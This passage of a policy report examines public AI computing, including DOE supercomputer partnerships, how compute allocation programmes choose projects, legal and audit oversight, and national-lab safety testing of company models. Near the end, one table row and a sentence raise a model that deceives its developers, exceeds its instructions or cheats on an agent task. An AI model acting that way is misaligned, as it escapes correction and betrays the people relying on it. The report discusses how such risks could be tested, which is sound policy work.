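By November 2026, there were reports that Gil's office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis. Gil rejected these reports in an interview with the American Institute of Physics (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The announced totals don't show whether he is right, because they don't separate new money from money that DOE would have spent on science anyway. The $293 million call equals about 3.5% of the Office of Science's annual budget. A shift of that size would be hard to see in the total, but it could end a small research programme.

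### Whose models do the laboratories use?

DOE plans to train general models, and said in its Argonne announcement that researchers would use Equinox and Solstice to "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". Neither machine was available for that work when Lux opened. AuroraGPT remains the main attempt by a DOE laboratory to train its own general language model, and its results so far are modest.

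Most other work is narrower. Besides scientific models, the ModCon consortium is building data pipelines, evaluation tools and software that coordinates AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) describes ModCon's goal as "self-improving AI systems for scientific discovery". The May report from gentic.news also mentions an open model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and fine-tuned on 100,000 about fusion. If each paper has 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the physics papers contain 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of Apertus's training data. The physics model's developers probably started from an existing model, because a new one could not learn much general knowledge from so little text.

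For general tasks, laboratories mostly use models that companies have trained. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 on Venado, and Sandia has its own copy of ChatGPT. Argonne offers researchers a range of language models through an inference service, which runs trained models on the laboratory's computers and returns the answers.

Supercomputer users have also brought in commercial models without waiting for permission. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, reports from the main American supercomputing conference that many had begun running Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, on shared machines, which the centres had not expected. He describes a study by Zheng and colleagues at Harvard, who recorded the programs running on login nodes five times a second and separated the agents' commands from those that people typed. The agents used file utilities 49 times as often as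 people did and searched whole directory trees 7.9 times as often. This activity does little harm on a laptop but can slow a supercomputer's file system for everyone.

National laboratories depend on private companies for the most capable general models, even when they run those models on publicly owned machines. Using company models is often sensible. A chemist who needs help with code gains nothing from waiting for a weaker public model, and the laboratory can use its own training time for data that companies don't have.

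### OpenAI's request for "strategic compute"

Running company models also takes chips, and OpenAI wants the government to have more of them. On 26 May 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses of Congress to ask for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical staff. The government would control this supply and have it ready before it was needed.

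Lehane argued that new models arrive every few months but new computing capacity takes much longer, so the government may be unable to use the latest model for cyber defence when it most needs to. He gave Venado as the example to follow, because Los Alamos already had a suitable machine when OpenAI's model became available. He also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI, and asked for something more lasting than a single payment. His letter did not propose a budget, number of chips or location, and left the method to Congress and the administration.

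Lehane compared the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil. The comparison fits the risk of a sudden shortage but not the cost of preparing for one. Oil can be stored underground for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and leaving them idle wastes most of their useful life. Lehane partly recognised this by asking for "refreshable" capacity, which would require the government to keep buying new chips. In practice, the government would also want to use the chips every day, so it would need rules on which users must give up their access in an emergency.

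The letter is about running frontier models, not training public ones. OpenAI would benefit directly, since a government with more secure chips could buy more of its services, but the government may still need those chips. Government-owned chips could run open-weight models or models from several companies if the contracts and software did not tie them to a single supplier, but Lehane did not ask Congress for that safeguard.

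### Europe's factories and gigafactories

In Europe, governments still pay for most public AI machines. In September 2026, EuroHPC chose the French company Bull to lead the €387 million contract for LUMI-AI in Finland. It was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised the company (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Public bodies are therefore buying the machine from a state-owned company, but AMD supplies the accelerators.

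LUMI-AI will belong to one of Europe's AI Factories, which are public computing centres with extra services such as staff training and help with data and software. EuroHPC had chosen 19 by October 2025. Start-ups can apply for free time on the machine, but unlike AMD with Lux, they don't get a guaranteed share of it by investing.

The planned AI gigafactories are closer to the American deals. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, the same number as Solstice. That averages €4 billion per site, about ten times the LUMI-AI contract. Companies and investors would pay roughly two thirds, and the EU and host countries would pay the rest and receive computing time in return. When the Commission asked who might be interested, it received 76 replies proposing 60 sites in 16 countries. Many regions want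 a gigafactory, but the replies did not commit anyone to pay, so it is unclear whether investors will fund five.

### What the public gains and gives up

The deals can give laboratories more computing than they could afford alone. DOE could not buy a machine the size of Solstice from its science budget without making large cuts elsewhere. It might also struggle to get the chips, because private AI data centres are taking so many of them. Partnering with the chip maker may get a laboratory current hardware sooner.

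The evidence that these partnerships deliver machines faster is mixed. Lux arrived quickly compared with Frontier, but months after its target date, and Equinox has also been delayed. Neither case shows that sharing the cost sped up delivery. DOE could have ordered a machine with chips already in production and paid for it in the usual way, if it had the money.

Laboratories already depend on a few suppliers, since most of the main American and European machines use AMD or Nvidia accelerators. One objection to partnerships is that they could deepen this dependence. DOE limits the risk by working with AMD at Oak Ridge and Nvidia at Argonne, and by keeping staff who can move software between the two companies' chips. But a supplier that has helped pay for a machine and holds years of computing time on it is harder to replace than one that only sold it. Cloud credits can create a similar dependence,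 because a team that builds its work around three years of free services will have to start paying or move everything when the credits run out.

These partnerships also create conflicts of interest. Nvidia is the largest donor to a consortium whose members advise on computing infrastructure, and it sells much of that infrastructure. AI companies can join the group on validating models while offering models of their own. DOE can fairly reply that nobody knows the hardware and models better than these companies, and that laboratories have designed computers with their suppliers for decades. That argument is stronger for designing a machine than for validating a model, because developers have an interest in which tests the laboratories use.

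Critics can also object that companies are using public facilities for private ends. On Lux, AMD's contribution helped create the capacity that its paying customers will use. DOE's half has about a third of Frontier's 16-bit peak, so researchers gain a lot even if they never use the other half. However, the site, its power supply and the laboratory's experienced staff are scarce, and a company that uses them may leave less for the next public machine.

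DOE charges private users a rate meant to cover its costs, which doesn't have to keep up with the rising market price of a GPU-hour. If the rate for Lux is well below the market price, the public is subsidising its commercial users. Oak Ridge lists the minimum purchase and contract length but not the price, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

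## Who decides what is trained and who checks the result

Companies can buy time on Lux, but most teams that train models on public machines have to apply for time. The people who judge those applications largely decide which models are trained on these machines. Auditors, regulators and outside testers may review a project later, and they have different powers over a national laboratory than over a private lab.

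### How the American programmes choose

INCITE, the programme that awards up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, runs one competition a year. For 2027, it took applications from 8 April to 15 June 2026 and planned to announce the winners in November. A panel of scientists from the relevant field, some of them from abroad, ranks the proposals. Staff at the computing centres separately check whether each team can use the machine well. INCITE's manager and the managers of the two centres then make the final choice as a committee.

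The success rate for proposals is high by the standards of research funding. For 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported 143 proposals for a total of more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 awards.

INCITE is meant for projects that can't run elsewhere. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a project should typically use about 20% or more of some major resource, such as a machine's processors, memory or network. A fifth of Aurora's processors is about 12,700 GPUs, three times as many as Apertus used at once. Teams usually train small language models in long runs on a few chips, which fit the guideline less well than short runs on many chips. Intel trained its two small Mula models on 2.4% of Aurora. A team can also qualify by showing that it needs some special feature of the machine, so the guideline doesn't rule out small models.

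The second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), gets 10–30% of the computing time and follows DOE's priorities more closely. Applicants must already have funding and must name a sponsor. Projects without input from the sponsoring programme "will not be competitive", according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits requests to 2 million node-hours on each of Frontier and Aurora. In the latest round, teams applied by 26 January 2026, and DOE promised decisions by 29 May for work starting in July.

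One ALCC award went to a team led by Harshitha Menon at Lawrence Livermore. The team received 700,000 node-hours on three machines for a year to study how language models write scientific software and to fine-tune some of them on Frontier, according to the lab.

The directors of the computing centres allocate another 10% of the time, according to slides from INCITE (2026). Teams can apply for it year-round and mostly use it to test their code before applying for a larger allocation. This time also covers the centres' own strategic programmes, so a laboratory could start its own model without entering a competition.

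### AuroraGPT's three million node-hours

Argonne's AuroraGPT project has one of the largest grants of computing time that any public language model has received. Argonne National Laboratory lists 770,000 node-hours on Aurora for 2025, and INCITE (2026) raised that to 3 million for 2026. INCITE usually awards no more than 2 million, and teams that want more have to make a special case.

Each Aurora node has six GPUs, so the 2026 grant comes to 18 million GPU-hours, three times the 6 million of the main Apertus run. The chips are different, so the hours are not quite equivalent. Intel rates an Aurora GPU at about 839 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, somewhat less than the chips in Alps. At the 31% utilisation of the Apertus run, the grant would provide

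$$(3 \times 10^{6}) \times 6 \times 3600 \times (8.39 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.31 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

about two and a half times the Apertus total. Aurora may well run less efficiently than Alps, but even at half that utilisation the grant would exceed what Apertus used.

The grant has to cover the whole planned series of models, as well as fine-tuning and tests, so no single model will get all of it. Still, a shortage of allocated time is unlikely to be holding AuroraGPT back.

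### The NAIRR pilot, EuroHPC and Britain

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot serves smaller projects. It gives researchers in the United States access to government machines and to services that companies donate. The National Science Foundation has coordinated it since 2024 and says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly quick application process. Applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. At least two reviewers read it, and successful teams hear within three months. They then have up to a year to use the resources.

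A committee with a member from every provider matches the chosen projects to machines and services. The providers include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies can see what academics plan to study. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the non-government partners, which matters if they want to look for faults in a company's model.

The pilot is too small to support a large training run. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) estimated in 2024 that all the computing time the pilot had allocated amounted to $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations at the chips' full speed. That is about half of what Apertus used. Most of the hardware behind that estimate was in Summit, which was due to close later that year. Vista in Texas, the largest machine with Grace Hopper chips on the January 2026 list, has 608 of them. A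 team with all of Vista for a year would have 5.3 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than the main Apertus run used.

In September 2026 NSF set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run it with a partner in Texas for $35 million over five years. The operations centre's announced duties are to run the portal, connect the providers and train users. They don't include testing the resulting models.

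In Europe, the wait depends on the size of the request. EuroHPC JU (2025) allowed four months for reviewing ordinary requests of up to 1.8 million node-hours, and six months for "Extreme Scale" requests of up to 3 million. Under a separate call for AI in science, EuroHPC JU promises access within a month of each cut-off date and awards time to good proposals in the order they arrive. Under the AI Factories scheme, LUMI offers companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days.

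Governments have a direct say over the biggest European grants because EuroHPC's Governing Board, which includes the European Commission and the participating states, approves the Extreme Scale winners. EuroHPC JU listed the board's most recent decision on 17 November 2026.

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes: one for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, one for up to 20,000 for small and medium-sized organisations, and one for 50,000 to 1.4 million. The largest possible grant is a little under a quarter of the GPU-hours used in the main Apertus run.

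Anyone who applies to AIRR agrees to mark up to five rival proposals within three to four weeks, according to *Additional Information* (2026) from UKRI, the UK's main research funder. Having applicants review one another saves the cost of finding outside experts, but it gives them a reason to mark their competitors down. To discourage this, UKRI rejects the application of anyone who consistently gives poor or unsupported scores.

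| Programme | Largest usual grant | In GPU-hours | Time from deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 2 million node-hours | 8 million on Frontier, 12 million on Aurora | About five months |
| ALCC | 2 million node-hours per machine | 8 million on Frontier, 12 million on Aurora | About four months |
| NAIRR pilot | Depends on the provider | Well below the main Apertus run | Up to three months |
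| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | 3 million node-hours | 12 million, at four GPUs per node | About six months |
| UK AIRR, largest route | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 1.4 million | Three to four weeks for the reviews alone |

### Merit, readiness and hardly a word about risk

None of the American programmes has a criterion on how a trained model could be misused. INCITE (2026) gives its reviewers a questionnaire on the importance of the problem, the method, the team and the computing time. A reviewer could raise a danger under the question on the project's broader impact, but the only example INCITE gives there is the economic or strategic value of an industry project. A separate form for the technical review (INCITE, 2026) covers the need for the machine, the team's readiness and the size of the request.

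ALCC applicants fill in a security questionnaire, but DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* lists only proprietary information, export control and privacy under that heading. DOE Office of Science's *2020 ALCC Review Questions* included a question for reviewers about "potential scientific, technological, or societal impacts", which could cover harm as well as benefit. The criteria in the current FAQ are relevance to DOE's mission, technical merit and the computing plan.

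The NAIRR pilot's six criteria for research projects are similar. Its first call, in 2024, favoured work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and the pilot gave examples such as testing models and making them harder to attack. This preference helped safety researchers get computing time but did not lead reviewers to check whether the other projects were safe.

EuroHPC has three criteria: excellence; innovation and impact; and quality of implementation. Britain is the exception, because AIRR reviewers must judge four things, including how applicants will handle "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". A team that planned to train a model on virus genomes would therefore have to address misuse, and a poor answer could lower its score. The check is still limited, because UKRI suggests a minimum of 250 words of comments for all four criteria together, and the reviewer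 may come from another discipline.

The American programmes can reasonably defend not requiring a page on the misuse of AI, because most of their projects simulate things like fusion plasmas, alloys and galaxies, and the page would waste those teams' time. The centres also forbid weapons design on their open machines and check projects for export-controlled material. But a project can pass those checks and still produce a dangerous model from harmless-looking inputs.

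A medical project in the 2026 INCITE round shows what such a review can miss. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and the Department of Veterans Affairs have trained two language models, with 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion weights, entirely on veterans' health data. They now want to train one with 100 billion weights that can read a patient's whole history, which commonly exceeds 126,000 tokens. They will use it to identify people at high risk of suicide and to predict frailty. INCITE granted them 700,000 node-hours on Frontier, or 2.8 million GPU-hours, and a smaller amount on Aurora. If they matched the utilisation of the Apertus run, the Frontier time would cover training on about 2 trillion tokens.

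The applicants must declare sensitive data like this, and the centre must protect it. But the INCITE forms don't require anyone to test whether the finished model repeats parts of a patient's record, or whether it misses suicidal patients in some groups more often than in others. Those checks depend on the researchers and on the health agency's rules for studies with patient data.

The size of a compute grant is also a poor guide to its danger. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, for example, fine-tuning a small model on dangerous biology took about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule, or 12 GPU-hours at the speed of the Apertus run. LUMI's four-day route offers 4,000 times as much. A risk review triggered only by large requests would therefore miss small fine-tuning runs that can make a model dangerous, although refusing the time would not stop a determined person, who could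 rent a GPU instead.

### Auditors, legislators and records requests

Once a project is running, the allocation programme mainly checks its progress. INCITE requires regular reports and reviews multi-year projects annually for missed milestones and changes in scope. The annual review might catch a team that won time for a chemistry model but started training a chatbot without reporting the change.

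The laboratory answers to DOE through its operating contract. Each year, DOE grades the contractors that run its Office of Science laboratories on eight areas, including research, management, safety and security. It publishes the grades, which affect the contractors' fees. None of the eight areas is specifically about AI models. DOE can add new duties to the contract by issuing an order, so it could require laboratories to test models before release without waiting for Congress.

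DOE's inspector general investigates fraud, waste and mismanagement at the department and its contractors. Federal rules protect contractor employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, and a scientist who thought a model was too dangerous to publish could try to use those protections. The independence of the inspector general's office has been in question since President Trump dismissed DOE's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

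The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. It covers how an organisation governs its AI, what data it uses, how well the system performs and whether anyone monitors it. An auditor could apply all four parts to AuroraGPT. GAO's December 2023 review of 23 agencies, including DOE, was narrower. It mostly checked whether they had complete lists of their AI uses and had met their legal deadlines. That kind of audit cannot detect a model that gives useful advice on growing a pathogen.

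The 2020 executive order that created the lists excluded AI research and development, so a model that a laboratory trains for science can stay off them until the government starts using it for something else.

In Europe, the European Court of Auditors checks EuroHPC's accounts every year. In 2024 it also reviewed the EU's AI spending as a whole and criticised the Commission for not keeping better track of results. Like GAO's review, the 2024 review was about management and money.

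Legislators can hold hearings, demand documents and cut budgets. They have the most influence over a machine before they fund it. They have less influence over co-funded machines like Solstice, because a laboratory that gets most of its hardware from a company needs less money from Congress.

Members of the public can file a records request, which they can't do with a private lab. Under DOE's rules, the Freedom of Information Act covers a contractor's records if the contract makes them government property. Officials can withhold classified material and trade secrets, so a request for the price of time on Lux might fail if AMD objects. Whether a model's weights count as a record is also unsettled. Requests are more likely to produce emails, contracts and test reports, usually after a long wait.

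### How the EU AI Act treats a public model

The EU's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a month before the release of Apertus, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

The Act exempts models that a team develops and uses solely for scientific research. A university can therefore train and study a model in-house without meeting these duties. The exemption probably ends when the university posts the weights for anyone to use, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A public laboratory could reply that it isn't selling anything and that the Act defines the market in terms of commercial activity. That argument is weakest when companies use the model in products, as some do with Apertus.

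Under the same guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. BLOOM, EuroLLM-22B, Prelude and Apertus all exceed that threshold. Their developers need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. Developers who release a model with public weights under a free and open licence don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the model. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify for this exemption, though winners of the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge could choose one.

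Stricter duties begin at $10^{25}$ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category if it judges the model capable enough.

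Apertus used about two thirds of that amount. At its speed, a run would cross the line after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{(3.0 \times 10^{14}) \times 3600} \approx 9 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

The extra training for version 1.5 brought the larger model's total to about $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, still below the threshold. EUROPA, the consortium that won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, should get about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations from its EuroHPC grant, so adding a modest amount of its own computing would take it over the threshold. The largest Extreme Scale grant, 12 million GPU-hours, would be enough by itself to exceed the threshold on JUPITER, whose chips are like those in Alps.

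EuroHPC could therefore award enough computing time to train a model that EU law presumes to be risky, after a review that has no separate criterion for risk. The only link between that review and the law would be the team's notification to the Commission. The duty to protect the hardware would also be awkward to meet, since EUROPA would be training on machines it shares with thousands of other users.

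The Act places fewer duties on the scientific models that national laboratories are best placed to build. Under the guidelines, a model that only generates DNA sequences is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it. Passing the $10^{23}$ or $10^{25}$ threshold would therefore not bring it under these duties, even if it could design a more dangerous virus. The Act does not cover models used only for defence or national security. If Argonne posted AuroraGPT online, it would also be difficult for the EU to fine the laboratory, because it belongs to the American government.

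### Two state laws written for companies

The main American laws on frontier models come from California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks.

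No public model with published figures comes near $10^{26}$. Even the whole AuroraGPT grant would provide about a sixth of that. A training run on Solstice could pass it in under three weeks at the speeds estimated earlier, so who counts as a developer may soon matter.

SB 53 applies to a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company or another non-governmental group. A state university is probably not one. A national laboratory is harder to classify, because the government owns it but a private contractor runs it. Lawrence Livermore's operator is a limited liability company in California, so it could fit the definition. However, the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate federal operations, and a contractor doing DOE's work would almost certainly cite that limit in its defence. It is also unclear whether the money DOE pays to run a laboratory counts as the contractor's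 revenue under the law's $500 million test.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill exempted accredited universities doing academic research. The governor then agreed changes, including the $500 million test, that brought the law close to California's. The law would therefore place little burden on a university that trained a very large model for research. A federal laboratory in New York could raise the same constitutional defence as one in California.

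### The White House accord and a laboratory's own rules

In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. No university or national laboratory is on the list.

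The government that negotiated the companies' voluntary accord also owns the laboratories, so it could apply the same rules to them without their signing it. The Secretary of Energy could require a safety team and an outside audit in the operating contracts, and could make them a condition of time on Lux or Solstice. These requirements would be firmer than the companies' promises because DOE can withhold a contractor's fee. Until DOE adds them, a laboratory that trains a large model has detailed duties on classified information, export control, cybersecurity and workplace safety, but much vaguer ones on the model's abilities.

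The accord covers only some of the companies in these partnerships. Nvidia has signed it and is helping to build Equinox and Solstice, but AMD, which has a share of the time on Lux, is not one of the six signatories. If one of AMD's paying customers trained a powerful model on Lux, the accord would bind that customer only if the customer had signed it.

### Laboratories as testers of other people's models

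National laboratories also test private labs' models, using knowledge that companies don't have. To find out whether a chatbot gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are secret and which mistakes would make a design fail. Only people with security clearances know that, and they can't explain it to the company's staff.

Anthropic began working with NNSA on this in 2024, when NNSA staff tested a Claude model for nuclear risks in a classified setting. In August 2025 the company said it and NNSA had also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in early tests. A student's question about reactors can look like a would-be bomb maker's, so the project needed NNSA's list of warning signs. Even a classifier with a small error rate will raise many false alarms when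 millions of people use a model and almost none of them are trying to build a bomb.

Biological risk is harder to test with written questions, because making a pathogen takes practical skill. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether an AI model that can see and speak helps people carry out standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. They planned to include both experts and beginners. If a beginner can do a task only with the model's help, that is better evidence of danger than the model's high score on a biology exam.

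In November 2024, the American government made this work more formal by creating a task force on testing AI for national security, which included DOE and ten of its laboratories. The testers advise, and the company usually decides whether to release the model. The public rarely sees the results, partly because a detailed report on what a model gets right about weapons would be dangerous.

Los Alamos also has a conflict of interest, because it has studied the dangers of OpenAI's models and depends on one of them for its work on Venado. The laboratory has good reasons to want honest results, since its staff would have to deal with the consequences of a nuclear or biological attack. But it would be better if the people who test a company's model reported to different managers from the people who need the company's next model.

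These testers could examine public models too. DOE already has the expertise to check AuroraGPT or a virus model trained for the Genesis Mission, but the INCITE and ALCC application forms do not require teams to use it.

### What each system would catch

A private lab's main internal control is its safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework sets thresholds, and the company tests each model against them during development. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute run further tests.

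A weakness of these frameworks is that the company writes the rules, judges its own results and can change both. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Outside testers depend on the company for access and may have little time to test before a release.

The public system has almost the opposite strengths. Outsiders judge a project before it starts, and auditors from outside the laboratory can review it afterwards. Neither group is likely to test the model.

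| Harm | Public project | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted computing time or favouritism | Likely to catch it, through peer review and auditors | Mostly left to managers and investors |
| Use of secret or export-controlled data | Likely to catch it before training | Depends on the company's own checks |
| Personal data repeated by the model | Checks access to the data; testing the model is up to the team | Company tests; privacy law applies |
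| Help with biological or nuclear weapons | Could miss it unless the team asks for a test | Likely to test for it |
| A model that deceives its developers or exceeds its instructions | Likely to miss it | Tests for it, with imperfect methods |
| Misuse after release | Can't see it if people run the weights themselves | Can monitor and block users on its own servers |
| Hiding a bad test result | Records requests and inspectors can expose it | Depends on staff, outside testers and reporting laws |

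The gaps in the middle of the table matter little for today's public models, because better models are free to download. The deception row may be the first to matter in practice. Menon's team at Livermore is already using public machines to train models that act as software agents, and an agent that cheats on its task can do damage with much less general ability than a model would need to help with a weapon.

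Narrowing the gaps would cost little. INCITE, ALCC and EuroHPC could briefly ask applicants who plan to train or fine-tune a model what it might do if misused and who will test it before release. DOE could send the few worrying cases to its own weapons and biology experts. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of fusion or genomics would sometimes judge the answers badly, and applicants would soon learn which phrases reviewers accept, as they do with most ethics forms. Good wording would help applicants less if the finished model were tested, but someone would have to pay for the testing, and INCITE and ALCC awards provide computing time and support, not money for staff.

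## Whether public computing changes who can build frontier systems

Governments could use public computing to let more groups build frontier models. They could share machines among academics, run one very large project, pay outside groups to build open models, or help fund machines that companies mostly use. A frontier model needs chips, data, experienced staff and steady funding. The largest private runs have used roughly 75 to 150 times as much computing as Apertus, so modest additions to existing programmes will not be enough.

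### Sharing machines among academics

The NAIRR pilot is the main American programme of this kind. In 2024 CSET compared the pilot's first machines with the leading models of the day. The machines had a combined peak of 3.77 exaflops, about as much as 5,000 H100s. Running together, they could have trained GPT-4 in 64 days at peak speed, or in about seven months at the utilisation of the Apertus run.

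AI projects could use the machines for only a small part of the time, though, because other scientists needed them too. The pilot had allocated computing time equivalent to running all the hardware at full speed for less than ten days. CSET judged this enough to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, but not GPT-4, and the pilot had divided it among many projects.

A task force that Congress set up to plan the full NAIRR recommended $2.6 billion over six years. Even that would have left academics far behind industry. A rough calculation from 2024 put NAIRR about 20 times behind by one method and 200 times by another, even if it spent all its money on chips and used them only to train large models. The gap has probably grown since, because the calculation assumed that companies' spending would rise slowly or not at all. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent nearly four times the $2.6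 billion on computing and infrastructure.

NAIRR never got that budget. It receives about $30 million a year (deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, 2026, *AI innovation*), which is 7% of the yearly average the task force wanted. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) lists the same amount for the pilot. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, $30 million would rent 10 to 20 million GPU-hours, or about two to three times the main Apertus run. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Existing government machines and donations from more than 25 private partners add to what the money can provide, but not enough to change the program's scale.

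The largest academic grants are now big enough to train a respectable model. According to TACC's *LCCF Allocations*, a team could request up to 500,000 node-hours on Horizon for six months in the machine's early period, though TACC expects most requests to be much smaller. Each node has two GPUs, so the largest grant would be a million GPU-hours. At 31% utilisation, that would provide about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 40% of the total used to train Apertus. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 180 such grants.

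Future funding is uncertain too. The president's budget request for 2027 would cut NSF, which runs NAIRR, by 54% to $3.9 billion. AAU, an association of research universities, notes that the cuts extend to AI programmes. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion instead, still 20% below the previous year (FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026)). This uncertainty would make it hard for a university to promise an engineer five years of work on a series of large models.

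Academics who win computing time normally decide what to train and keep control of the result, but donated computing can come with more direction from the donor. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to three NAIRR projects cloud credits worth as much as $3.5 million each, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The teams also got Microsoft's research platform and advice from its experts. This support is generous by academic standards, but a team that wanted to expose faults in Microsoft's models would have reason to seek computing from another source.

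California is considering a public cluster, called CalCompute, for start-ups and non-profit researchers. SB 53, which also regulates large AI developers, creates a consortium to work out what the cluster would cost, who could use it and who would run it, preferably within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. The law doesn't set a size for the cluster. New York is further along with Empire AI, a shared machine for the state's universities. In August 2026, NSF announced a programme for state and regional computing hubs.

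These state projects could help many researchers who now have little or no access to AI chips. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reported that academics with any access typically had between one and eight chips. Harvard, one of the best-equipped universities, had bought 384 H100s. A researcher who goes from eight chips to 384 can study different things, but GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 newer chips.

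### One very large public project

Several proposals would put enough chips in one place to compete at the frontier. The most detailed is the "CERN for AI" proposed by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The name refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together because none could afford its accelerators alone.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, estimates that its proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of the money, and the institution would also earn income by licensing technology and renting out computing. The first members would be the EU and EEA countries along with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. A board of their representatives would have final control. Two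 independent expert boards, one on the institution's mission and one on scaling up and deploying models, would advise in public.

The think tank proposes setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC has. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as the American research agency DARPA does, and permanent staff would handle work that needs close collaboration or tight security.

The budget would pay for a computer large enough to train frontier models. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with leading companies by 2026. Each superchip has two GPUs, and at 31% utilisation, 400,000 of these GPUs could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 19 days and one the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 37. *Building CERN for AI* estimates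 that €400 million, the most that can be spent on computing at one of the EU's AI Factories, buys and connects about 5,000 GB200s. At that price, 200,000 would cost €16 billion, or roughly half the budget.

But 2026 is nearly over and nobody has ordered the chips. 400,000 of these GPUs would equal about a million H100s in computing power, and OpenAI already had the equivalent of an estimated 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Governments set budgets slowly, and a budget that matches one year's frontier soon falls behind. The sum is also very large for European science. Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts it at a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

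Europe has so far divided its money among several sites and projects. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the case made by professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens for a single centre with long-term public money. They warn against diluting or repackaging the idea of a CERN for AI. Even if EuroHPC's four largest GPU machines worked together for nine months with no other users, they would provide only about $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations, roughly half the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

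Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, suggests a more global version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI securely, safely and in the global interest. He says he isn't totally sure this is the right plan. Bringing in the companies would solve most of the staffing and chip problems, but they would have to give up a lead that they have spent tens of billions of dollars to win.

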